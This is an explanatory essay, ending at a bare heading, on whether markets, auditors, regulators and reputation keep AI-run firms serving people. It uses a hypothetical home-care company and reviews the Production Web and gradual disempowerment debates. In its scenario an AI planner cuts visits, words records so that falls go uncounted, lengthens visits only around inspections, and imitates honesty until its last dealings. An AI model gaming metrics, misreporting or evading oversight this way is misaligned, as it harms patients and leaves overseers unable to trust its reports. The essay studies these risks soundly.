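# Whether market discipline, audits and competition keep AI-run organizations in line

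## AI-run organizations and the outside checks meant to hold them

An AI-run organization is a firm or other body in which AI systems make most of the everyday operating decisions, such as whom to serve, what to charge, how long a job should take and what to record about it. People may still own the organization, sit on its board and do the physical work. A few small examples already exist. In *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, Stanciuc (2026) described three digital businesses that a startup's AI agents run under a human owner's direction. Much larger ones may follow. Economists explain the limits on a firm's size partly by the cost of motivating and informing people, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the obstacles to unbounded growth seem intrinsic to humans and not to AI agents.

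Some researchers fear that AI-run organizations will gradually stop serving human ends. Sceptics answer that customers, investors, regulators and others would punish any organization that did. A hypothetical company helps show where the two sides disagree.

### Wrenfield Home Care

Wrenfield is a publicly traded company that looks after 4,000 mostly elderly Americans in their homes. Human nurses and aides make the visits. AI systems do nearly everything else, including accepting or turning away patients, setting the length of visits, hiring, answering complaints, sending bills and filling in the patient assessments the government requires. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays Wrenfield a fixed sum per patient per month. Three human directors meet every quarter and read a summary written by an AI system.

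Suppose the directors told the planning system to raise profit while keeping the firm's published rate of serious falls low. Over two years the system cuts visits from 50 minutes to 35, since shorter visits cost less and patients rarely complain. Aides no longer have time to clear a hallway or notice that someone has become unsteady, and more patients fall. The system that fills in the assessments has come to use wording under which many of these falls do not count as serious, because records worded that way kept the published rate down. Nobody ordered the shorter visits or the new wording, but profit is up and the published rate looks excellent while more patients are falling.

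This is drift, a lasting move of an organization's actions away from what its owners, customers or the public want. A software bug that someone soon fixes is not drift. An organization can drift from what one group wants while still satisfying another. Wrenfield's shareholders are getting what they want for now, so a penalty that depends on their displeasure will not occur. The published fall rate is a proxy metric, a number that outsiders watch because they cannot directly observe what they care about.

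Economists would call this a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) who knows more about the work and does not fully share the principal's aims, as when a homeowner hires a builder. Owners use bonuses, promotion and the threat of dismissal to bring human managers' aims closer to their own. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models the case where the agent is an AI system. In the model, the owner knows the system's objective but cannot directly enforce how it uses its computing capacity. The system splits that capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a "proxy score", for example passing an evaluation without solving the problem it was meant to test. Wrenfield has several layers of these relationships. Patients and Medicare rely on the firm, shareholders rely on the directors, and the directors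 rely on the software, whose summaries provide most of what they know about a patient's home.

### The worry and the reply

People who expect drift to be common argue that competition causes it. A firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that does not, so directors review less and less, and the staff who might once have refused an instruction or called a journalist no longer work there. In the longest versions of this story, such as the Production Web and gradual disempowerment, people end up depending on an economy that no longer serves them, even though no AI system ever seized power.

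Sceptics reply that outsiders can keep Wrenfield in check. Families can switch to another agency, investors can sell, Medicare can stop paying and lawyers can sue. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said in an interview with O'Reilly that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions." He and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that existing controls on consequential decisions, from financial controls to safety rules, already form several layers of protection. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that when a harm builds up slowly, people have the chance to understand it and respond as it emerges. That seems right, provided somebody is measuring the harm, but the only routine measurement at Wrenfield is improving.

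In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that firms in many industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, competed by cutting safety, because they could push the costs onto others and buyers found safety hard to judge. They say regulation ended those races. The remaining dispute is therefore whether public and private outsiders together would keep a firm like Wrenfield in line.

### Who the outsiders are

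An outside check is any party outside the organization that can notice and penalize its bad conduct. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists the market, liability law and regulation as sources of incentives to make safe products, along with motives other than profit, such as a company's own wish to avoid doing harm. Wrenfield faces outside pressure from seven groups.

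| Outside check | What they can see | Penalty they can impose | Why they would bother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The visits, but not whether a longer one would have prevented a fall | Moving to another agency | Their own health, or a parent's |
| Investors and lenders | Accounts, public ratings, news | Selling shares, charging more for credit, backing a takeover | Their own money; short sellers profit when the share price falls |
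| Auditors | Ledgers, contracts, board minutes, letters from regulators | A critical opinion on the accounts, or resignation | Professional rules, reputation, fear of lawsuits |
| Regulators | Reported data, complaints, patient files during an inspection | Fines, stopped payments, a change of management | Legal duty and political pressure |
| Courts | Whatever evidence the two sides bring | Damages and orders to stop | They must rule, but only after someone sues or prosecutes |
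| Rivals | Prices, job applicants from Wrenfield, patients who switch | Taking its business, reporting it | Market share |
| The press | Leaks, families' stories, public data | Publicity, which can set the others moving | Readers and professional standing |

Market discipline is the outside check that works through lost sales, lower share prices, more expensive credit or takeover. The groups that check an organization also give one another information. For example, under the US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an allegation serious enough to raise doubts about a care provider's compliance may come from a patient, a relative, a third party or a newspaper article.

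People often credit auditors with more than they undertake. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US listed companies. Its *AS 1000* requires an external auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high level of assurance short of certainty, that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is big enough to matter to an investor. An auditor who signs Wrenfield's accounts therefore vouches for the revenue and the costs, but not for the visits. If shorter visits saved money, the saving belongs in the accounts as profit, and an honest auditor will confirm it.

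Auditors also don't search for every kind of lawbreaking. The PCAOB's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024) separates violations that directly affect the figures, such as breaches of tax law, from violations in a company's operations. Auditors must search for violations that directly affect the figures as they would for error or fraud. For operational violations, which would include most breaches of care standards, they must stay aware of the possibility and investigate once specific information reaches them. So Wrenfield's auditor depends on someone else noticing such a breach first. The board proposed a broader duty to identify relevant laws and regulations in June 2023, but three years later the PCAOB's *Noncompliance with Laws and Regulations* page still listed that proposal as the latest action.

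### Five steps to a penalty that works

Before any of these groups can change what Wrenfield does, they have to complete five steps:

1. Notice the conduct.
2. Trace it to the organization.
3. Have a reason to act.
4. Act in time.
5. Impose a cost large enough to change behaviour.

Noticing is already hard in home care run by humans. *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, checked falls with major injury and hospitalization in Medicare claims against the agencies' own patient assessments and found that the agencies had left out 55% of them. Agencies with the lowest fall rates on Care Compare, the government's public comparison site, were less likely to report these falls than agencies with higher rates, so a family that picked the agency with the best score may have picked one that left more falls out. The office's *Nursing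 Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* found the same pattern in nursing homes. Wrenfield's assessment software would thus be doing what human-run agencies already do, perhaps more consistently. But investigators found the missing falls because they had a second record, the claims, that did not rest on the agencies' assessments.

Even if a daughter learns that her father's fall went unreported, she would struggle to trace it to Wrenfield's visit policy, since frail people also fall under excellent care. Only a comparison across hundreds of patients would reveal the pattern, and Wrenfield holds the visit data. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually tie a crash to a product and the maker's reputation suffers at once, with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the platforms caused. Home care looks closer to social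 media in this respect.

Customers and investors have little reason to act on third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither trade with nor invest in the organization. The daughter gives up shifts to look after her father. A stranger waits longer in an emergency department because Wrenfield's patients fill the beds. Neither can punish Wrenfield by taking their custom elsewhere, and the stranger has never heard of it. Wrenfield's shareholders are content. Pinter's model includes the same gap on a larger scale. When AI agents divert capacity, they raise the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy, but each investor takes that probability as given and ignores their own small contribution to it. Only regulators, courts and the press are left to act on this sort of harm, and they may have more urgent cases.

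The timing of inspections can also weaken them as a check. The Medicare agency, CMS, allows up to 36.9 months between inspections of any one home health agency. *Why Last-Minute Compliance Efforts Fall Short* (2026), from the accreditation body ACHC, criticizes the way some agencies prepare for the inspection date and not for the years between. An AI planner could easily do the same by lengthening visits as an inspection approaches and shortening them the week after. It could do this even if the directors had only told it to pass inspections and no one had asked it to deceive. More generally, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that human overseers struggle to follow agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail where an action is irreversible. Home health care carries this risk, because a patient who breaks a hip at 85 often never fully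 recovers.

Finally, penalties may be too small to change a company's behavior. CMS can fine a failing home health agency, suspend its payments, dictate a plan of correction or put in temporary managers. But if short visits save Wrenfield $6 million a year and a penalty arrives about one year in three, any penalty below $18 million leaves the policy profitable. Temporary managers would also take over a company with hardly any human schedulers left, so they might have to keep the planning software running just to get aides to patients the next morning.

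Limited liability restricts what victims can recover in court. A company's owners can lose what they put in, but creditors and victims cannot claim the owners' other property. Without this rule, few people would buy shares in firms they do not control. But suppose Wrenfield runs each city through a separate company, and one of these, with $2 million in assets and no insurance, owes injured patients $10 million. The patients go without the other $8 million, and the AI systems that made the decisions have no savings to seize. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. The prospect of damages does not fully deter such a company.

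A check works only if all five steps succeed, so its chance of working is the product of the chances of each step. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given success at the steps before it, the check works about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If better-worded records then cut the chance of noticing to 10%, the check works only about 4% of the time. Heavier fines barely help, because even if the fifth step never failed, the check would still work only about 5% of the time.

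A sceptic can fairly reply to this arithmetic that there are seven checks. If each had a 33% chance of success and they operated independently, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. Even at 4% each, the seven together would stop Wrenfield in roughly one case in four. But that calculation depends entirely on the checks being independent. If customers, investors, regulators and reporters all rely on the same published fall rate, which Wrenfield's own software produces, they will either all notice a problem or all miss it. If the chance of noticing is one in ten, the whole system's chance of success is capped at 10%, however many watchers join it. This tendency of several checkers to make the same mistake on the same case is called correlated error. The figures here are invented and prove nothing about real firms, but they show what would be useful to measure.

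### The evidence available

Five kinds of evidence bear on these steps, but none comes from observing a large AI-run firm over many years, because there has not been one.

Economic models can show which conditions make market discipline work, but their results depend on the modeller's assumptions. In Pinter's model, market prices restrain an AI system that diverts capacity from useful work. As it diverts more, firms want less labour, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable at the margin. This restrains the system only because Pinter assumes that it values the firm's profit. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible magnitudes. Their central estimates imply fairly little diversion, but their adverse scenarios can imply much greater losses.

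Case histories of frauds and safety failures follow a single organization through all five steps in more detail than any model. But almost all of them cover conduct that was eventually exposed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often misconduct is exposed. Statistical studies across firms try to estimate this detection rate, the share of all misconduct that comes to light. Researchers have to infer how much misconduct remains hidden, and their estimates vary with the method.

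Experiments provide better evidence about cause and effect. In field experiments, researchers can change how inspectors are paid or chosen and see how their real reports change, though a result from one industry in one country may not hold elsewhere. Laboratory experiments give researchers more control but are less like real business, because the stakes are small and sessions last only an hour or two. Both kinds test people. Experiments with AI agents test the relevant kind of decision-maker, but usually in simulated or very small businesses over short periods, and the models used are often out of date within a year.

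## The case that competitive markets keep AI-run firms serving people

The sceptics' reply draws on economic ideas much older than AI. The strongest version doesn't require anyone to trust or even understand the software that runs a firm. Wrenfield has to cover its costs whatever its planning system's actual goals are.

### Selection by profit

The economist Armen Alchian gave the basic argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that managers cannot simply aim at maximum profit, because any choice has many possible outcomes. But firms that make profits survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the people on that road are still driving, and an onlooker might take them for shrewd planners. If the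 petrol stations move to another road, different drivers get through, although nobody has changed course.

Suppose fifty home care companies each use a planning system whose goals nobody can read. One of these systems spends a tenth of its company's revenue on computing that is no use to patients or owners. That company has to charge more than its rivals or run at a loss, and it eventually closes without anyone having diagnosed the fault. Working without a diagnosis is a serious advantage of competition, since people may never learn to read an AI system's goals with confidence.

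However, a firm only has to beat its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which somebody wins even if every runner loafs. If all fifty companies cut visits to 35 minutes, the one that does so at the lowest cost prospers. Long survival is also weak evidence of quality. Alchian borrowed an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. Similarly, an investor could learn little from one AI-run firm's ten profitable years without knowing how many such firms had started.

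*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews formal models of the argument. If firms grow by reinvesting their profits and prices stay fixed, the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. Once prices respond to what firms do, the ranking can change as capital moves between them, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only limited reserves, so a long enough run of bad years will bankrupt it. A firm that hoards more cash is more likely to last. Selection can therefore favour a company that keeps its owners' money over one that pays it out, which is close to the drift that people fear.

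### Takeovers and careers

Investors don't have to wait for a badly run firm to fail. The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (1965) that control of a company is a valuable asset that people buy and sell. Suppose a wasteful planning system has reduced Wrenfield's market value to $300 million, but the business would be worth $400 million if it were well run. A bidder can buy the shares for $340 million, vote in new directors, replace the software and gain $60 million. The threat of such a takeover gives directors a reason to reduce the waste before a bid arrives. AI might strengthen that threat, because a new owner could perhaps replace a planning system faster than a whole management team.

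Manne assumed that a company's share price closely follows how efficiently its managers run it. Takeovers seem to work roughly as he described. Lehn (1999), in *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics*, noted that the targets of hostile bids generally had low share prices relative to their assets and had often spent spare cash on unprofitable projects. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2011) estimated that a fall in valuation from the upper quartile to the lower quartile adds 7 percentage points to a company's chance of being acquired, which averages 6%.

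Takeovers protect patients from bad care, though, only if bad care costs the company money. Wrenfield's short visits save it $6 million a year, and the share price reflects the saving. If conscientious directors went back to 50-minute visits, the price would probably fall, and a bidder could profit by cutting the visits again.

Bids are also expensive. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, put more weight on managers' careers. Shareholders who spread their money over many companies have little reason to watch any one closely. Managers have much more at stake in a single firm, because their future pay depends on the record of the firms they have run. Junior managers also watch their seniors, partly because a failing firm hurts their own prospects and partly because they can be promoted past a boss who slacks. Outside directors act as referees and have their own reputations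 to protect.

Much of this disappears when software replaces the managers. A planning system has no salary to lose, and Wrenfield has no ambitious deputy who knows about the unrecorded falls. The software's supplier still wants next year's contracts, and the three directors still want seats on other boards. These incentives are real, but they depend on what other companies can find out about the supplier and the directors. In Wrenfield's case, other companies can see only its profit and its published fall rate.

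### From profit to what people want

Market selection, takeovers and managers' career incentives all push firms towards profit. The first welfare theorem of economics sets out conditions under which pursuing profit also serves people. If those conditions hold, a competitive market reaches a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

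To prove this, suppose a rearrangement makes one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, the goods it gives that person must cost more than they can afford, or they would have bought them already. The goods it gives everyone else must cost at least as much as they spend now, assuming that people can always use a little more of something. So the new set of goods costs more than everyone's combined income. But those incomes include the profits of every firm, and firms have already chosen the most valuable production possible at those prices, so nobody can produce the goods the rearrangement requires.

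The argument needs four conditions, and home care strains each of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Where Wrenfield falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Informed buyers | People know the quality of what they buy | Families see a visit but not the fall that a longer one would have prevented |
| No externalities | No trade imposes costs or benefits on outsiders without their agreement | A stranger waits in an emergency department because Wrenfield's patients fill the beds |
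| Price-taking | No buyer or seller is big enough to influence the price | Wrenfield may be one of two agencies in a county, and Medicare sets what it pays |
| Complete markets | People can trade every good now, for every date and every way the future might turn out | Nobody sells a contract that pays out if poor care leads to a fall three years from now |

AI could make price-taking even rarer if AI-run firms outgrow today's companies. Missing markets also weaken selection among investors. Blume and Easley explain that when markets are complete and investors are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs eventually hold all the wealth. With incomplete markets, over-optimistic investors can survive and accurate ones can disappear, because the optimists bid up the price of an asset and the others sensibly respond by spending more now and saving less. Investors who overrate a firm like Wrenfield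 might therefore never go broke.

No real market meets these conditions exactly. *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (Stiglitz, 1991) reviews a theorem, proved by Stiglitz and Bruce Greenwald, that a market economy with imperfect information and incomplete markets is generally inefficient, even by a standard that allows for those limits. A government that faced the same limits could in principle make some people better off without making anyone worse off. The theorem doesn't show that a real government would find the right policy. It also doesn't establish how large the loss is, so the harm from falling slightly short of the conditions could still be small.

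Even a perfect market weights people's wants by how much they can pay. Suppose one family will pay $200 for the convenience of an extra hour of a nurse's time, and another can pay only $30 for an hour that might keep a grandmother out of hospital. The first family gets the nurse. That outcome is Pareto optimal, and so is one where a single person owns nearly everything. Economists usually answer that a government can redistribute money and then let people trade. So the case for markets depends on who has money, which AI may change a great deal.

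### Aligned firms and their owners

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the optimistic view in an online exchange with the computer scientist Andrew Critch. A firm whose AI systems are aligned, meaning that they try to do what their owner wants, can automate everything, trade at full speed with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any rival. Christiano asked where such a firm would end up using its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition explains why the firm would produce and invest a lot, but not why the proceeds would go to anyone except the owners.

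Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI does all the work, people lose their wages, but the income goes to those who own the capital. AI systems can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, a growing supply of copies might keep those wages close to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Owners and officials could also ask a truthful AI adviser whether their present course leads to disaster.

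Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the worry depend on either misaligned AI or a few people holding too much power. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is only partly reassuring, because if a few hundred owners controlled the economy, their firms could obey them perfectly and still act very differently from how the public wants.

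Narayanan and Kapoor add in *AI as Normal Technology* that new technology spreads only as fast as people, organizations and institutions can change. Before Wrenfield can hand its decisions to software, Medicare has to accept the records, insurers have to cover the risk and nurses have to learn new routines. Each step gives somebody a chance to object. Slow adoption delays the handover, but it doesn't determine how much control the directors keep once the software is in place.

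### The Production Web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario that ends very differently. Companies adopt management software because those without it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, and they replace their remaining workers on generous terms. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Because human-run banks are too slow, the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Antitrust cases are hard to bring because they require evidence of harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. Directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies gradually use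 up the farmland, water and air that people need.

Critch tells several versions of the story to show that the details matter little. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who get there no matter who is in front, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the group. Similarly, fixing or closing one company would leave all the others under competitive pressure.

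Christiano thought the story skipped the decisive step. If a firm's automated chief executive is aligned, why doesn't it explain to the board what is happening? Critch answered that the board has told it not to, because regular meetings to check the company's direction slow the company down. The system warns the directors that without the meetings its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying.

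Critch thinks alignment comes in degrees and small shortfalls matter. A score of 0.9999 looks like 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation assumes that small departures pile up and nobody ever corrects them. Customers, auditors and courts are supposed to correct them, and much of the dispute is about whether they will.

Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while moving ever further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He would fix the system first, whereas Critch wanted more researchers to work on how companies and countries could agree to slow down. But Christiano granted that many people will be fairly content with such systems, because the systems seem to do a good job and pass the best audits humans can follow, so commercial incentives may not produce safe AI. Whether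 or not Wrenfield's planning system counts as misaligned, its directors are satisfied and have no reason to replace it.

### When people stop earning wages

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to doubt that firms would keep serving people. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people buy things with money they earned by making things for others. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, the money will no longer go mainly to workers, and firms will have less reason to make what workers want. The market would operate as before, but workers' wants would have less influence on what firms produce.

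Workers would also lose other kinds of influence. A strike by Wrenfield's schedulers would once have stopped the visits, but Wrenfield no longer has any schedulers. A company with a bad reputation may struggle to hire good people today, but in future it could run as many capable AI workers as it could pay for. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments tax and regulate human labour heavily and AI hardly at all, so a board pays extra to keep its human staff. If young people expect AI to take a job, they have less reason to train for it, which leaves fewer people able to judge the AI's work later.

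People could grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, and the prosperity may hide the shift. In a harsher outcome, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities.

Davidson would answer that people can live on investments or on taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the burden to the state. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, as some oil-rich governments do now, and citizens who depend on its payments are poorly placed to defy it. Davidson doubts that property would depend on the state any more than it already does. But a worker who loses her savings today can go back to work. If nobody's labour is worth much, anyone who loses their savings may go hungry, as a retired person who loses a pension may today.

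Even people who keep their shares may not get what they want from them. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that companies should pursue their shareholders' welfare rather than a high share price. The two goals conflict when a company does damage that its shareholders cannot undo as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Suppose a Wrenfield shareholder's father is also a Wrenfield patient. The short visits earn her a few extra dollars, but that money can't undo the injury if he breaks a hip. She may also bear part of the cost of his operation if she owns shares in his insurer.

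One answer to Christiano's question is that a firm can faithfully maximize its share price and still work against its shareholders. Aligning the firm with everything they care about would prevent this, but someone would have to find out what that is, and Wrenfield's directors have asked only for profit and a low fall rate.

### How fast careful owners lose ground

Critch also worries that organizations whose only aim is to acquire more will outgrow those that spend something on human ends. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if people save 99% of their income on average, someone who saves only 95% will lose about half of their share of the economy by the time it has grown 10,000-fold.

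The answer depends on how saving affects growth. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the person's wealth multiplies by 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, even though they spend 5% of their income throughout. Their share falls to about 69% of what it was, so on this assumption Christiano's estimate was too pessimistic.

The result is very different for people who save less. Christiano put the world's present savings rate at about 25%. Under the same formula, someone who saves 25% while others save 99% becomes only about ten times richer, and their share falls to roughly a thousandth of its starting value. This is the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people are comfortable but have little say.

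It also matters whether people spend out of income or wealth. Suppose one person spends 5% of their wealth each year, others spend 1%, and the economy grows 10% a year. After about 97 years, the economy has grown 10,000-fold and that person's share of total wealth has fallen to about 2% of what it was.

Christiano's underlying claim is that keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of a much richer economy's income. That seems plausible if food, land and energy stay cheap relative to income, but Kulveit and colleagues fear they may not. Christiano also pointed out that taxes usually move a good deal of money from people who save a lot to people who save little. But all these calculations depend on a person starting with some capital and earning the same return as everyone else. Someone who has only a wage starts with a share near zero, so it doesn't help them if that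 share declines slowly.

### What theory leaves open

Both sides expect competition to push firms towards automation, but they disagree about how much human control costs. A careful firm can match its rivals almost indefinitely if keeping people in charge is cheap, but it will shrink or close if doing so is expensive. Suppose Wrenfield earns a profit of 5% of revenue. Its directors could easily afford to have a nurse review every care plan if that cost 0.3% of revenue, but at 6% they would have to drop the review, raise prices or lose money. No general model can supply this cost, which will differ between home care and, say, software.

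They also disagree about whether owners will get honest advice. Arguing against his own view, Davidson suggested that companies might sell AI advisers that flatter their users, because users like them and candid ones make the seller look bad. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely that commercial pressure would suppress every warning. Buyers can check some advice against results, and a company's own staff would want the truth. Theory cannot show whether the pressure to flatter or the pressure to be candid is stronger.

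People also disagree about what governments would do. Carl Shulman, who joined the exchange between Critch and Christiano, argued that the leading powers already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that aligned AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would end in human extinction this century. Neither view follows from the welfare theorem or from the logic of selection.

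The selection models also don't show how long selection would take in a case like Wrenfield. In Alchian's example, drivers on the wrong roads soon run out of petrol, but a company that saves money by harming patients may operate for years before families, Medicare or a court make the harm expensive for it. Field studies of competition can measure some of that delay.

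## Models of reputation and of organizations with little future to lose

Customers who learn that a company has cheated them can leave, and the company may then lose more than it gained by cheating. This threat works without a court or an inspector, but only if the company has enough future profit to lose, and economists have worked out how much is enough.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a firm earns an extra profit π in every period for as long as customers trust it. In any period it could secretly cut quality and gain a further sum G. Customers would find out by the next period and never come back. The firm values a dollar due next period at δ dollars today, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If it stays honest, it keeps future profits worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which add up to δπ/(1−δ). A firm that cares only about money therefore stays honest as long as

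G ≤ δπ/(1−δ).

Let π be 10 and G be 100. At δ = 0.95, honesty is worth 190, so the firm doesn't cheat. Now add a 10% chance in each period that the firm closes for unrelated reasons. The effective δ falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, honesty is worth only about 59, and the firm cheats. In this example, any closing risk above about 4% per period makes cheating more profitable. Thin margins or customers who are slow to notice cheating have the same effect.

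| Case | Gain from cheating | Future profit lost | Does the firm cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable firm | 100 | 190 | No |
| 10% chance of closing each period | 100 | 59 | Yes |
| Customers take two periods to notice | 195 | 181 | Yes |
| Competition halves π to 5 | 100 | 95 | Yes |

Wrenfield's reputation depends on its published fall rate, which cheating currently improves, so under the formula, the company has no reason to stop.

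### Why honest firms must charge more

In Klein and Leffler's model (*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, 1981), customers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. This assumption favours market discipline, but every firm still cheats if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because it then has no future profit to lose. Customers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality, which they can check before they buy. To get anything better, they have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

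Competition punishes waste, but it also removes the profit that makes honesty worthwhile, which weakens the argument that it keeps firms in line. Wrenfield couldn't raise its price even without competitors, because Medicare sets it. If the monthly payment barely covers the cost of 50-minute visits, Wrenfield has little future profit to lose by shortening them.

High profits normally attract new firms that undercut the old ones. In the model, customers distrust any lower price, so newcomers compete by spending money on things that would be worthless if the customers left, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral, so a machine that the firm could resell provides less of it, and a machine on a short rental provides none.

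Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the price that honest firms need. It equals the cost of good quality plus a premium, which is the interest rate per period times the saving from cutting quality to the legal minimum. If a good home visit costs $100, the worst legal one costs $60 and the interest rate is 5%, the premium is $2. But an earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, shows that poor detection acts like a higher interest rate. If customers see the true quality in only one period out of ten, the premium rises to $20.

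Regulation can reduce that premium. If inspectors enforced a standard that costs $80 a visit, cheating would save half as much and the premium would fall to $10. Good inspectors therefore make reputation work better, although people who would prefer a cheaper visit can no longer buy one.

### A last period that everyone can see

Endgame defection is cheating by a party that expects few future dealings and so has little reason to protect its reputation. Game theorists often study it with the prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who meet repeatedly can score more over time by cooperating.

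A known last round can destroy that cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short proof for a related game in which a donor can give up money to help someone else. In the last round the donor has no future to protect and keeps the money. Everyone can foresee this, so generosity in the second-to-last round can't change what happens in the last, and the donor keeps the money then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Klein and Leffler note that if customers know the date when a firm will close, no premium is high enough to guarantee quality. But if they only know that it will close some day, a premium can still work.

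In practice, cooperation often survives until near the end, and two papers published together offered an explanation. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) studied a chain store that faces potential rivals one after another. Starting a price war costs the store more than sharing the market. If everyone knows this, backward induction predicts that every rival will enter and the store will always share the market.

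Now suppose the rivals think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys price wars. Each rival gains half a unit if the store gives way and loses half a unit if it fights. A store that dislikes price wars will now fight anyway, because giving way once would reveal that it dislikes them. In a line of 20 rivals, the first 17 stay out, and the store might give way only against the last four. If the rivals think the chance is only 1%, the store might give way only against the last seven. The four and the seven don't depend on how long the line is.

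Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, got a similar result by supposing that the store might follow a fixed rule. That fits AI-run firms well, since customers could reasonably suspect that a company's software is honest by design. A system not designed to be honest could profit by imitating an honest one until its last few dealings, so customers could not tell from years of good conduct which kind they had. Both papers are about a firm that scares off competitors, and a reputation for doing that is bad for customers.

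### New names and second-hand names

Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating can't return under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, drop that assumption. In their model, players face a different stranger in a prisoner's dilemma each period and can take a new identity for free. If everyone treats newcomers well, a player can cheat, change names and start again.

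One way to discourage players from changing names to escape a bad record is to have established players defect against some newcomers, who accept this until they have a record of their own. This also hurts honest newcomers. If 10% of players leave and are replaced each period, about 5% of the benefits of full cooperation are lost. At 25% turnover, the loss is about 14%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes.

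An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor honest people. Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed that an intermediary give each person one permanent pseudonym per market, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. This would be harder with AI-run firms, because one owner can register dozens of companies and any number of copies of a program can run at once. The pseudonym would therefore have to belong to a human owner.

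A firm can also buy another firm's good name. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market where customers can't see a change of owner, and found that good names never go only to good firms. Being able to sell a name can also keep owners honest. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* describes owners who keep working hard until they retire because they want a good price for the firm, though this incentive can collapse if sales become public. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) found that a reputation can keep its value even when customers see the sale. In Filipovich's (2000) models, trade in names never improves the quality that buyers get and sometimes makes it worse.

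Judging by the earlier numbers, which view holds probably depends on how likely the business is to close. In the stable case, a trusted name is worth 200 to a buyer who stays honest and 110 to one who cheats at once, so the honest buyer can bid more. With a 10% chance of closing each period, the name is worth only 69 to the honest buyer but still 110 to the cheat, so the cheat can bid more.

### Sellers before they leave

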